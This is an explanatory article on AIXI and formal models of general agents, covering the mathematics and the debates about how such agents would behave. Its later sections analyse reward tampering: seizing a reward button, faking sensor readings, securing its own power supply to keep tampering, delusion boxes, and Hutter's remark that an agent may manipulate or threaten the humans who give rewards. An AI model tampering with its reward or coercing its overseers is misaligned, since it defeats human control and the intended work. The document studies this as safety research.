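# AIXI and other formal models of general agents: what they settle about advanced AI behaviour and alignment

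## What is AIXI, and what does its definition fix?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an artificial agent that starts with no particular knowledge of its environment, learns about it from experience, and chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 and developed it in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI combines sequential decision theory with the theory of induction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Sequential decision theory gives the best actions for an agent that already knows how its environment will respond. Solomonoff's theory predicts how a sequence of data will continue when the process behind it is unknown, provided that some computer program could have produced the sequence. Hutter replaced the known environment that decision theory requires with Solomonoff's predictor. The current textbook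 is *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Hutter, Quarel and Catt.

A universal agent is one defined to learn and act well across all environments a computer could simulate, and AIXI is the standard example. It is incomputable, so nobody can run it as written. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence and suggests that it may relate to working systems roughly as thermodynamics relates to a recipe for a combustion engine. AIXI is useful for AI safety because it is defined exactly, so researchers can try to prove or refute, for this agent, claims that a very capable agent would resist shutdown or seize control of its own reward.

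### The loop of actions and percepts

The agent and its environment interact in numbered time steps. At step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ to the environment, which returns a percept $e_t$ consisting of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, usually a number between 0 and 1. Leike's doctoral thesis on AIXI and related agents, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network. The robot's observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a set goal.

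The history is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. The value of a policy in an environment is the expected total reward, usually discounted, from following that policy there.

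Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the set-up with a guessing game. Two coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess earns a dollar. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the policy "always guess 1" earns 50 cents a round on average, while "always guess 2" earns 25. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, "always guess 2" averages 81 cents a round and "always guess 1" averages 18. A good player who does not know how the coins are weighted therefore starts with 1, keeps count of the results, and changes its guess if they suggest that another would earn more.

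In symbols, the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ from the first step onwards is

$$V_\mu^\pi=\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\Big],$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the weight that the designer puts on reward at step $k$, $\Gamma$ is the sum of all those weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the histories that $\pi$ and $\mu$ produce together. The weights have to add up to something finite, since an endless sum of undiscounted rewards may have no finite total. Dividing by $\Gamma$ keeps every value between 0 and 1.

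Most work on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward) assumes that the latest percept contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The theory of universal agents drops that assumption, so an environment may react to something the agent did a million steps ago. The environment may also contain traps that the agent can never escape. The theory still assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model and acknowledges that it fits a chess program much better than it fits a machine whose computation is part of the physical world.

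### The universal mixture

The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it cannot simply calculate the best policy for that environment. It needs a list of possible environments and a degree of belief in each.

Each candidate hypothesis is a program $q$ for a fixed universal Turing machine $U$, which is in effect a programming language that can express any computation. The program reads the agent's actions and prints percepts in reply. Legg and Hutter consider only computable environments because most conceivable probability rules have no finite description, so no one could ever test an agent in them, and most also have too little structure for an agent to learn. This restriction still allows random percepts, since only the rule has to be computable. A random environment amounts to a large family of deterministic programs, one for each possible outcome of the random choices.

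Each program then receives a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. This is the chance that $\ell(q)$ tosses of a fair coin would spell out exactly that program. A program ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times lighter. Short programs count for more, in line with Ockham's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, but every program that fits keeps some weight. Adding up the weights of all programs that would have printed the percepts $e_1\ldots e_t$ in reply to the actions $a_1\ldots a_t$ gives the universal mixture, written $\xi$:

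$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{q\,:\;U(q,\,a_{1:t})\text{ begins with }e_{1:t}}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

To avoid double counting, the sum leaves out any program that merely extends another program already in it. The programs take whatever is to the right of the double bar as input, and the mixture assigns no probability to it. $\xi$ therefore predicts percepts given any sequence of actions, but does not predict which actions the agent will take. Hutter called such objects "conditional" in his 2005 book, and Leike renamed them "contextual" because the older word suggests a joint probability over actions and percepts that does not exist.

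AIXI learns by Bayes's rule, which multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to what happened and then rescales. This permanently eliminates any deterministic program that printed a wrong percept, while the remaining programs keep their weights relative to each other. A probabilistic hypothesis loses weight when something happens to which it gave low probability, but it is not eliminated.

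The probabilities this prior assigns to the next percept can sum to less than one, which matters in several disputes discussed later. This happens because some programs print a few percepts and then stop printing, either because they halt or because they run for ever without printing again. Suppose the only possible percepts are 0 and 1, and that after a certain history 30 per cent of the surviving weight belongs to programs that print 0 next, 60 per cent to programs that print 1, and 10 per cent to programs that print nothing more. The forecasts are then 0.3 and 0.6, which sum to 0.9. A probability assignment that can fall short of one in this way is a semimeasure, and the missing 0.1 is the semimeasure loss. Rescaling the forecasts to 1/3 and 2/3 removes the gap and preserves their ratio, and Solomonoff proposed a normalisation of this kind. Hutter's AIXI leaves the gap in place. Some authors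 interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying and others interpret it as ignorance, a choice that affects what they conclude about shutdown.

### Dominance, and what the agent learns from it

The mixture owes its power as a predictor to one inequality. Since $\xi$ is a sum of terms that are never negative, it is at least as large as any one of them. For every environment $\nu$ in the hypothesis class (the set of environments to which the agent gives non-zero prior probability) and for every sequence of percepts,

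$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;\ge\;w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

where $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of $\nu$, a constant that does not shrink as the history grows. This property is dominance.

Dominance limits the number of prediction mistakes in a deterministic environment. Suppose the true environment is a deterministic program 100 bits long, and someone always bets on the percept to which $\xi$ assigns the highest probability. When a bet is wrong, $\xi$ assigned the actual percept a probability of at most one half, because it assigned another percept at least as much. Each mistake therefore at least halves the probability that $\xi$ assigns to the true sequence so far. Dominance keeps that probability from falling below $2^{-100}$, so the bettor makes at most 100 mistakes, even over an infinite lifetime.

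Leike states a similar bound for random environments, comparing the bettor with one who knows the true probabilities. The expected number of extra mistakes is at most a constant that depends on the environment's complexity, plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of mistakes the informed bettor makes. In a deterministic environment, the bettor eventually stops making mistakes, but Leike adds that the mixture's confidence in the correct next symbol approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function.

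All of this concerns only percepts that occur. When an agent follows some policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$, dominance limits its errors about the history that $\pi$ and $\mu$ produce, but not its errors about what other actions would have brought. Leike likewise proves that, with probability one, the agent's estimate of the value of the policy it follows converges to the true value. But the agent may never learn that something else would have gone much better, because if it underrates an action, it may never try it and so never receive a percept that corrects the estimate.

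### The formula

AIXI chooses, at every step, the action with the highest expected total reward according to the universal mixture. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line, for an agent that lives $m$ steps and has now reached step $k$:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\;U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

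It reads most easily from right to left.

The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The first $k-1$ actions and percepts have already happened, so a program that prints a different percept at any of those steps contributes nothing, and AIXI learns only by excluding programs in this way. Converting the weights to probabilities would require dividing by the total weight of the remaining programs, but this divisor is the same for every action being compared, so leaving it out doesn't change which action AIXI chooses.

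The square bracket contains the total reward from the present step to the end of the agent's life. It excludes past rewards because no action can change them.

Maxima and sums alternate to the left of the bracket. The sum over $o_mr_m$ averages over the possible last percepts, and the maximum over $a_m$ picks the best last action for each possible history before it. The same pair repeats for each earlier step, back to the present. At the far left, $\arg\max$ returns the best action itself instead of its expected total reward. The pairs follow the order of events. The agent sees percept $k$ before choosing action $k+1$, so the choice can depend on that percept. Moving all the maxima to the left of all the sums would describe a different agent, one that commits at the start to a fixed list of actions.

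Later arguments depend largely on two features of this line. First, past and future actions both enter the programs as inputs in the same way, and no program in the sum is required to account for where they come from. Second, the formula maximises over every future action, so AIXI evaluates its present options on the assumption that it will keep maximising the same quantity, with the same prior, at every remaining step.

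### A worked example

The real sum runs over infinitely many programs. Cut down to three, it fits on a page. Let the agent have two buttons, left and right, and let each percept be a reward and nothing else. The three programs are these:

| Program | Length | Weight | Prior probability | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ | 2 bits | 1/4 | 4/7 | Left always pays 0.5, right always pays 0 |
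| $q_2$ | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/7 | Left always pays 0.5, right always pays 1 |
| $q_3$ | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/7 | Left pays 0.5 until the first press of right, which pays 1; every later press of either button pays 0 |

The weights add up to 7/16, and dividing each by that total gives the prior probabilities. The third program is a trap of the kind that researchers tend to assume does not occur in ordinary reinforcement learning.

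Suppose the agent acts for three steps. If it starts with left, it receives 0.5 whichever program is true, and it learns nothing. The most reward it can expect from the remaining two steps is 1, so starting with left is worth 1.5 in total.

Now suppose that it starts with right. With probability 4/7 the reward is 0. Only $q_1$ predicted that, so the posterior probability of $q_1$ is 1, and the agent spends its last two steps on left for a total of 1. With probability 3/7 the reward is 1. That eliminates $q_1$ and leaves $q_2$ and $q_3$ with weights of 1/8 and 1/16, hence posterior probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Pressing right again then has an expected return of 4/3 over the two remaining steps (2 if $q_2$ is true, nothing if $q_3$ is), while pressing left and following it with right, the best use of left, has an expected return of 1. So the agent presses right, and this branch is worth $1+4/3=7/3$.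 Altogether,

$$\tfrac47\times1+\tfrac37\times\tfrac73=\tfrac{11}{7}\approx1.57.$$

AIXI presses right, even though doing so has a lower expected reward on the first step (3/7 against 0.5) and there is no added bonus for curiosity. It presses right because it can use the result to decide what to do next. Genewein and colleagues describe the general case in the same way, saying that AIXI explores when it expects the information to increase its total reward and stops once it is sure enough about its environment.

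The example also shows how much an action's value depends on the maxima over future actions. An agent that had to choose all three presses in advance would do best to press left every time, which is worth 1.5. If a stuck relay, for instance, made the agent repeat its first press, starting with right would be worth only 1. The figure of 11/7 holds only for an agent that will still choose well at steps two and three. The formula can represent a stuck relay only as an environment that does not respond to the action symbols it receives.

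### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter started from a different end. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into a sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version, in the notation above, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^\pi,$$

where the sum runs over the computable environments and $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length of the shortest program for it. The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy is its value averaged over all environments, with simple ones weighted more. Apart from details about which environments to admit and how to discount, this is the quantity that AIXI maximises, so AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

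As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment. In the worked example, the policy "always left" collects 1.5 in each of the three environments, while AIXI collects 1 in $q_1$, 3 in $q_2$ and 1 in $q_3$. AIXI does worse in two of the three environments, but its gain in $q_2$ is large enough to give it the higher weighted average, 11/7 against 3/2. Different weights could change this ranking.

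The weights are therefore the natural target for a critic. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decision-making performance across many environments, but rejects Ockham's razor as the justification for the formula. Genewein and colleagues reply, in effect, that the prior is not arbitrary and follows from first principles of algorithmic information theory. Part of that is hard to dispute, since equal positive weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to a finite total, so some environments must count for more than others. But the need for unequal weights does not show that simpler environments should get the larger ones.

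### What the designer still has to choose

Hutter writes that AIXI's behaviour is completely and uniquely defined once one fixes finite sets of actions and percepts, a "reasonable" universal machine $U$, and a lifetime $m$. Leike seems right to be more cautious. Two actions can tie for the maximum, in which case the formula does not determine which to take, and the choice of $U$ is a large one to leave open.

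The choice of $U$ matters because program length depends on the language. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed size, so changing the machine alters the length of the shortest description of any environment by at most a constant number of bits. But that constant can be large, and even a small change can alter behaviour. If $q_3$ needs 3 bits and $q_2$ needs 4, with the rest of the example unchanged, starting with right is now worth 9/7 and starting with left is still worth 1.5. The agent therefore presses left at all three steps, sees 0.5 each time, and ends with the same beliefs it began with. The definition of universality also allows machines on which the agent does far worse.

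The horizon has a similar effect. With the original program lengths, an agent that lives for one step presses left, an agent that lives for two values the buttons equally, and an agent that lives for three presses right. A designer can also discount future reward instead of fixing a lifetime. The most common discount is geometric, which multiplies the weight of reward by a constant factor at each step. Legg and Hutter calculate that at a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and little more than 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away, so the agent in effect plans about 20 steps ahead. They object that any such limit is too short for some task (five moves are enough for tic-tac-toe but too few for chess). Discounting by $1/k^2$ makes the agent look ahead in proportion to its age. For their own measure, they avoid choosing a horizon or discount by admitting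 only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so any preference for early or late reward is built into the environments rather than the agent.

The last part of the definition is the reward channel. Legg and Hutter wanted an agent that people could give any goal. Building in one goal would have tied the agent to it, and explaining goals in words would have required an agent that already understands language. A numerical reward signal avoids both problems. The agent always has the same narrow goal, to make the numbers large, and the designer sets its wider goal by deciding what causes them. For a robot controlled by AIXI, Hutter suggests combining battery level, the condition of the robot's body, and praise or punishment from a teacher. The formula contains only the rewards received, $r_k$ to $r_m$, and not what causes them.

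## How does a formal definition settle a dispute about behaviour?

In 2012 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), replied to a critic of the institute's work on AI risk. He wrote that when he explained to would-be designers of advanced AI how their designs would go wrong, most of them answered that this was of course not what they had meant. He named Hutter as a rare exception, because Hutter had specified AIXI so exactly that, after some discussion with people from the institute, he had come to see that it would "kill off its users and seize control of its reward button".

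A reader slightly acquainted with Hutter doubted this and wrote to ask him. Hutter replied, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." Yudkowsky agreed that the reply should be public. He thought Hutter tended to talk himself out of things he had accepted, but admitted that his own memory might be wrong. He recalled Hutter answering the worry with a variant of AIXI that discounts the future very steeply. It would sit in its box pressing its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. Carl Shulman, who had helped with Yudkowsky's essay, had seemed to be the only witness, but he remembered overhearing a similar conversation with a different AI researcher, Jürgen Schmidhuber.

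Nobody is likely to establish now what Hutter said, but he wrote in his 2005 book that AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". He thought it would probably resist doing so, because hacking was unlikely to help its long-term survival. So two people who knew the formula drew different conclusions from it. The formula determines what AIXI does, but someone still has to work out what that is. Shulman, who was on Yudkowsky's side, acknowledged that no one had proved what an AIXI built in the real world would do, so "open questions" was a fair description of that narrow point.

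### Reasoning about machines that nobody can build

Yudkowsky calls the general method unbounded analysis, which means working out what a program would do if it had far more computing power than physics allows. His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He correctly argued that a man was hidden inside it, but he also claimed that no machine could play chess, because chess moves don't follow necessarily from one another as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a procedure for perfect play, which is to search every possible continuation to the end of the game. No computer could finish that search, and Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 47 years later, but Shannon understood, as Poe had not, what a chess program had to do. Yudkowsky concludes that someone who can't solve a problem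 even with unlimited computing power is still confused about what kind of work the problem requires.

His other reason is that the designer of an informally described system can answer any objection by appealing to a feature that the description left out, whereas AIXI's formula is complete and leaves its defenders no such feature. On a mailing list for AI researchers, Yudkowsky complained that Bill Hibbard had made this kind of appeal when they argued about whether reward alone could make an AI safe. Hibbard had replied that Yudkowsky was forgetting temporal credit assignment, the part of a learning algorithm that works out which earlier action earned a later reward.

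Hibbard later took up much the same method. In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) borrow the term "exploratory engineering" from Eric Drexler, who used it for the study of devices that known physical law permits but that nobody can yet make. Their best-known precedent is Richard Feynman's 1959 argument that physics allows someone to write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. They also cite Alan Turing, who described what computers could and could not do before anyone had built one. Testing and formal verification, they point out, apply only to particular systems that already exist, but a proof about a class of agents can come earlier. One such proof, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, shows that if the environment can alter an agent's memory, then in some situations the simplest randomising agent does better than the most intelligent possible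 deterministic one.

Yudkowsky is willing to analyse AIXI even though it would need infinite computation, but Muehlhauser and Hibbard exclude the original version because it is uncomputable. They work with variants and assume that the environment contains a finite amount of information.

The comparison with Feynman somewhat overstates the method's strength. Feynman argued from physical laws that apply to every possible device, but no law requires a future AI to maximise expected reward under a universal mixture. A closer precedent, which Muehlhauser and Hibbard also give, is Butler Lampson's work of 1973. Lampson used theoretical models to identify the confinement problem, the difficulty of keeping a program from leaking the data it handles. Engineers could learn from his models what to look for, but the models did not show that any particular computer had the fault.

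### From a claim to a theorem

AIXI's formula contains only actions, percepts and programs, not users or a button, so the 2012 claim is neither true nor false until someone translates it into the formula's terms.

The translation starts with a comparison of values. Let $\pi_s$ be a policy that takes control of the reward signal, and let $\pi_w$ be any policy that goes on with the intended work. The claim is then that after some history $h$,

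$$V_\xi^{\pi_s}(h)>V_\xi^{\pi_w}(h).$$

AIXI follows a policy with the highest value under $\xi$, so if this holds for every $\pi_w$, AIXI stops doing the intended work.

AIXI chooses actions by their value under $\xi$, which reflects what it expects, but how well it fares depends on their value under the true environment $\mu$. People often show informally that seizing the button would yield more reward under $\mu$, then conclude that AIXI will seize it. That conclusion also requires $\xi$ to predict that reward, which it may not do for an action AIXI has never tried.

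The next step is to specify the environments, which here are those in which some sequence of actions fixes the reward at its maximum from then on. The assumptions must also be stated, for instance that $h$ contains enough evidence to make this result probable under $\xi$, and that the horizon is long enough to make the effort worthwhile. Whether reward tampering follows depends on which assumptions one accepts. Once everything is written out, someone can either prove the inequality or find a case that satisfies all the assumptions and violates it. One such case refutes a claim about every environment, but not a claim about most of them.

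Researchers who work on universal agents use a small set of tools for this last step.

| Tool | How it decides a claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | It sets a floor under the probability that $\xi$ gives to the true percepts | The limit of 100 mistakes in a deterministic environment 100 bits long |
| Purpose-built environment | One environment in which a general claim fails is enough to refute it | An environment that alters the agent's memory and so favours an agent that acts at random |
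| Adversarial universal machine | A programming language chosen to make one odd hypothesis very short shows how far a result depends on the prior | Leike's proof that AIXI can repeat a single action for ever |
| Limit theorem | It shows where the agent ends up, usually without a date | AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy approaches the truth |
| Computability class | It ranks objects by how hard they are to compute, which can show that one cannot contain the other | AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class |

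We can also learn very little from a correct proof. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter and Leike showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality is no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that acts at random.

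### Would AIXI conclude that its actions have no effect?

In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a physical agent modelled on AIXI would probably come to doubt that its actions affect anything, and would then behave erratically. He imagines the agent as a computer in an indestructible box, with one wire carrying percepts in and another carrying actions out. The universe outside follows simple laws, which the agent has inferred. Specifying what passes along the two wires takes another 10,000 bits.

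Two programs then predict the agent's percepts perfectly. The "control" program simulates the universe but sets the outgoing wire to whatever action it receives as input. The "physics" program ignores its input and simulates the whole universe, including the computer in the box, and this simulated computer puts the right signal on the outgoing wire. The physics program is shorter because it needs no instructions for setting the wire. Christiano estimates the difference at about 10,000 bits, which would give the control program only $2^{-10{,}000}$ times the weight of the physics program. A commenter objected that the outgoing wire should take few extra bits to locate once the program has located the incoming one. Christiano agreed that the true difference was substantially lower but thought it was still large enough.

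Christiano knew that this was not yet a disaster, because a hypothesis on which the agent's actions change nothing gives no reason to prefer one action to another. He worried about slightly longer programs, such as one that ignores all actions except a particular string of 19 bits, which triggers a large reward. That program is far shorter than the control program, so it and the many programs like it would determine the agent's actions. The agent would try one such string after another, or do something equally arbitrary.

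Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who works on the theory of AIXI, replied that AIXI does not work like this. In Hutter's definition, every program receives the actions as input, so a hypothesis gets no extra weight for explaining them. Wyeth added that hypotheses in which the environment computes the actions should cancel out of the agent's decision anyway.

Wyeth is right about the definition, but this does not fully answer Christiano, who also gives the programs the actions as input. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on the physics program explaining the actions. That program is shorter because it doesn't need code to connect the input to the simulated world. A program that uses the input still needs that code, even when the actions are supplied.

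Free input does change the range of competing programs. Another commenter supposed that the outgoing wire leads to a repeater, which sends each action back as the next percept. If the agent never sees anything else, "copy the input" is a complete hypothesis a few bits long, while the physics program still has to describe a universe with a computer in it. So the ranking Christiano relies on holds only in some environments.

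The formula also confirms that hypotheses in which the agent's actions make no difference to its reward are harmless in themselves, even when the agent is almost certain of them. Suppose that 99.9 per cent of the weight belongs to programs in which the agent receives 10 units of reward whatever it does. In the other 0.1 per cent, pressing left brings 6 units and pressing right brings 5. The expected reward is then 9.996 for left and 9.995 for right, so the agent presses left, as it would if the 99.9 per cent did not exist.

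For AIXI itself, the dispute ends because AIXI is not computable. Christiano asks the reader to pretend that the computer in the box performs perfect Solomonoff induction. But no program can compute AIXI's choices in general, so no program can simulate a universe with AIXI inside it, and AIXI considers only programs as hypotheses. This also rules out the magic-string programs, which would have to contain the same simulation. Christiano answered this kind of objection by pointing out that people cannot simulate themselves either, yet readily believe that physics governs their behaviour. That is a good point about people, and perhaps about approximations of AIXI, but AIXI cannot hold a belief that loosely, because it gives weight only to complete programs.

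Christiano was mainly concerned with an approximation running on real hardware, and the formal definition doesn't settle how that would behave. He suggests that such an agent might avoid the problem because it can check at almost every step that the control program gets the outgoing signal right, but has time to check the physics program only occasionally, and the unchecked steps count against the physics program. He thinks this solution is fragile, because an agent able to watch its own circuits would see where its actions come from. Commenters proposed instead that every program that adds reward for some string has a counterpart of equal length that takes reward away. But the two need not cancel, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent usually gets 0.1, the string can add as much as 0.9 but remove no more than 0.1. Neither side defined the approximation they were arguing about,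 so there was no precise claim to prove.

### Claims that depend on an added assumption

In a January 2025 defence of AIXI, Wyeth complained that most criticisms of the model are "so informal that it is not clear whether or precisely why they are correct". In his essay series *AIXI Agent foundations*, he proposes to restate those criticisms as theorems, and predicts that many of the faults can be repaired or never arise in practice. His complaint is fair, but it also applies to his own reply to Christiano, where he says that the troublesome hypotheses "would probably just cancel out".

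Wyeth had also remarked that Christiano's argument would suit an agent that has to predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) define such an agent, Joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. It applies Solomonoff's predictor to a single sequence containing both actions and percepts. Programs therefore gain weight by predicting the agent's actions too, so one that predicts actions well but percepts badly can outweigh one that models the environment correctly. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this kind of agent would fail.

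The proof uses a very simple environment in which the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit back as its reward. AIXI's mixture contains this environment, so by dominance the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards never falls below a fixed positive number, whatever the agent does. But there is a sequence of actions on which Joint AIXI never fully learns that the environment copies it. On that sequence, the probability it gives to the correct next reward is below 1 by at least a fixed margin infinitely often, so the product of these probabilities goes to zero.

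This result assumes that an adversary picks the actions and that no program can generate the sequence. If Joint AIXI instead rescales its forecasts to sum to one, as Solomonoff proposed, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment in the class, even against an adversary, provided that the percepts never stop. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether Joint AIXI would ever produce the sequence that defeats it if it chose its own actions. The claim that an agent fails to learn if it predicts its own actions is therefore true, false or undecided, depending on who chooses the actions and whether the forecasts sum to one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Joint AIXI as an illustration of what goes wrong with this approach, and notes that Joint AIXI's inventors never offered it as a good design.

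*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) proves that if an agent's utility function has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, because short programs can describe payoffs that grow much faster than the programs' weights shrink. The proof depends on what the paper calls some plausible assumptions and "maybe one not-so-plausible assumption". Because these are stated openly, a reader who rejects the theorem can see which assumptions to dispute.

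### Claims that the formalism cannot express

Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, asked how an agent like AIXI would negotiate with someone who can read its code. A human-like agent might want to run a particular computation internally so that the other party could see it was committed to a bargain. Wyeth points out that the question makes no sense for AIXI, because an uncomputable agent has no code to read. Soares avoids this problem by discussing AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of its programs. But the answer may then depend on the details of that version.

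Soares also argued that AIXI is of little use for studying self-improvement, since the formula assumes that AIXI will still be AIXI at every later step. Wyeth agrees that the original model does not cover self-improvement. No action in the formula replaces the rule that selects actions, and the argument that AIXI would carelessly drop an anvil on its own computer starts from the same gap. The formula also contains nothing that represents human interests, so proving that AIXI's behaviour would be bad for people requires a separate formal account of what people want.

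Soares may well be right that an agent that can rewrite itself behaves very differently from AIXI, but a critic who wants to prove this must first extend the formalism. Yudkowsky warns of two ways in which such extensions go wrong.

One mistake in formalizing a problem is to leave out the part that made it hard. Suppose someone wants to know how an agent could build a successor at least as capable as itself and trust it to share its goals. Letting the agent simulate the successor exactly and check what it will do makes the mathematics easy, but it requires the agent to be larger than anything it builds, so it doesn't address the original question. Yudkowsky regards a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign. He recommends stating exactly what the solution left out and making it a requirement for the next attempt.

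The other mistake is to give the hard part a symbol and leave the symbol undefined. A designer worried about the anvil might say that the agent adds a term $R$ to the expected reward from its actions, where $R$ is the expected utility of any effect that damages or alters the agent. Unless the designer also says how to calculate $R$, nobody can derive from the formula whether the agent drops the anvil.

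## Would such an agent take control of its own reward?

Reward tampering, also called wireheading, means raising the reward signal by interfering with the process that produces it, instead of doing the task the designer meant to reward. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare it to experiments in the 1950s in which rats kept pressing a lever that stimulated the reward circuits of their brains, even when they could have been eating.

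Hutter suggested in 2005 that AIXI might hack its reward feedback, but would probably resist for the sake of its long-term survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs. He was discussing agents with no people to manipulate, for instance because the reward depends on the agent's own upkeep. If people hand out the rewards, he thought, a sufficiently intelligent agent may manipulate or threaten them. He called this a "general sociological problem" that any intelligence superior to ours would cause, not a fault specific to AIXI.

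### What the survival argument needs

Survival matters to AIXI only as a means of collecting more reward. Hutter's argument therefore also requires that tampering shorten the stream of reward and that the agent look far enough ahead for the loss to count.

Take a robot that earns reward for keeping its battery charged. It has three options:

- It can work honestly and earn 0.6 at every step for ever.
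- It can fake the battery reading, which brings a reward of 1 for ten steps, after which the battery is flat and the robot gets nothing more.
- It can spend ten steps without reward building itself a safe power supply, then fake the reading and earn 1 for ever.

If rewards are discounted geometrically by a factor $\gamma$ and values are scaled between 0 and 1, honest work has a value of 0.6, quick tampering $1-\gamma^{10}$, and secured tampering $\gamma^{10}$.

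| Discount factor | Honest work | Quick tampering | Secured tampering | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.651 | 0.349 | Fake the reading at once |
| 0.93 | 0.600 | 0.516 | 0.484 | Work |
| 0.99 | 0.600 | 0.096 | 0.904 | Secure the power supply, then fake the reading |

Hutter compares honest work with quick tampering, and he is right that an agent with a discount factor above about 0.912 prefers the work. But patience also makes secured tampering more attractive, and above about 0.950 the robot prefers it to working. In this example, the robot stays honest only if its discount factor is between those two figures.

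The variant of AIXI that Yudkowsky remembered, which steeply discounts future reward, belongs in the top row because it has little reason to defend its button against threats far in the future.

Secured tampering might also fail. If failure leaves the robot with nothing, then at a discount factor of 0.99 the plan needs a success rate of about 66 per cent to beat honest work. For a more patient robot, the required rate falls towards 60 per cent but no lower, because honest work already earns 60 per cent of the maximum reward. If honest work earned 99 per cent of the maximum, the plan would need a success rate above 99 per cent. The survival argument therefore holds in some environments and fails in others. This fits a remark that one listener attributed to Hutter after a talk in 2010, that he could prove tampering won't happen in some cases, but not in all.

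### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), first considered agents that cannot die and so risk nothing by tampering. They split the environment into an inner environment, which contains everything the designer cares about, and a "delusion box", which the inner environment's output passes through before it reaches the agent. Each action consists of a program $d_t$ for the box to run and an ordinary action on the inner environment. If the inner environment outputs $o^e_t$, the agent receives $d_t(o^e_t)$. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the box's program, so nothing in it can react to the tampering.

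They then compared four agents that choose actions by the same rule but maximise different things.

The reward-maximising agent is AIXI in all but minor details. It programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of a delusion box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least $P$, even if we count the reward in worlds without a box as zero. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if we grant the agent full reward in all those worlds. The first figure exceeds the second when

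$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects 0.6 from honest work will therefore use the box by the time it is about 71 per cent sure that the box exists. It may well start earlier, because both estimates understate the appeal of tampering.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches a fixed goal, halved for every step it has to wait. But it recognises the goal only by its observations, and the box can supply those. If the real work takes 15 steps and faking the observations takes 10, faking is worth 32 times as much, provided the box exists. Ring and Orseau therefore estimate that the agent will try faking once it gives the box a probability above 1/32.

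The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It needs fewer mistakes to learn that it has a delusion box than to learn everything else about its environment. Once it considers it more likely than not that its environment contains a box, it programs the box to output something predictable and no longer sees the data that were hard to predict.

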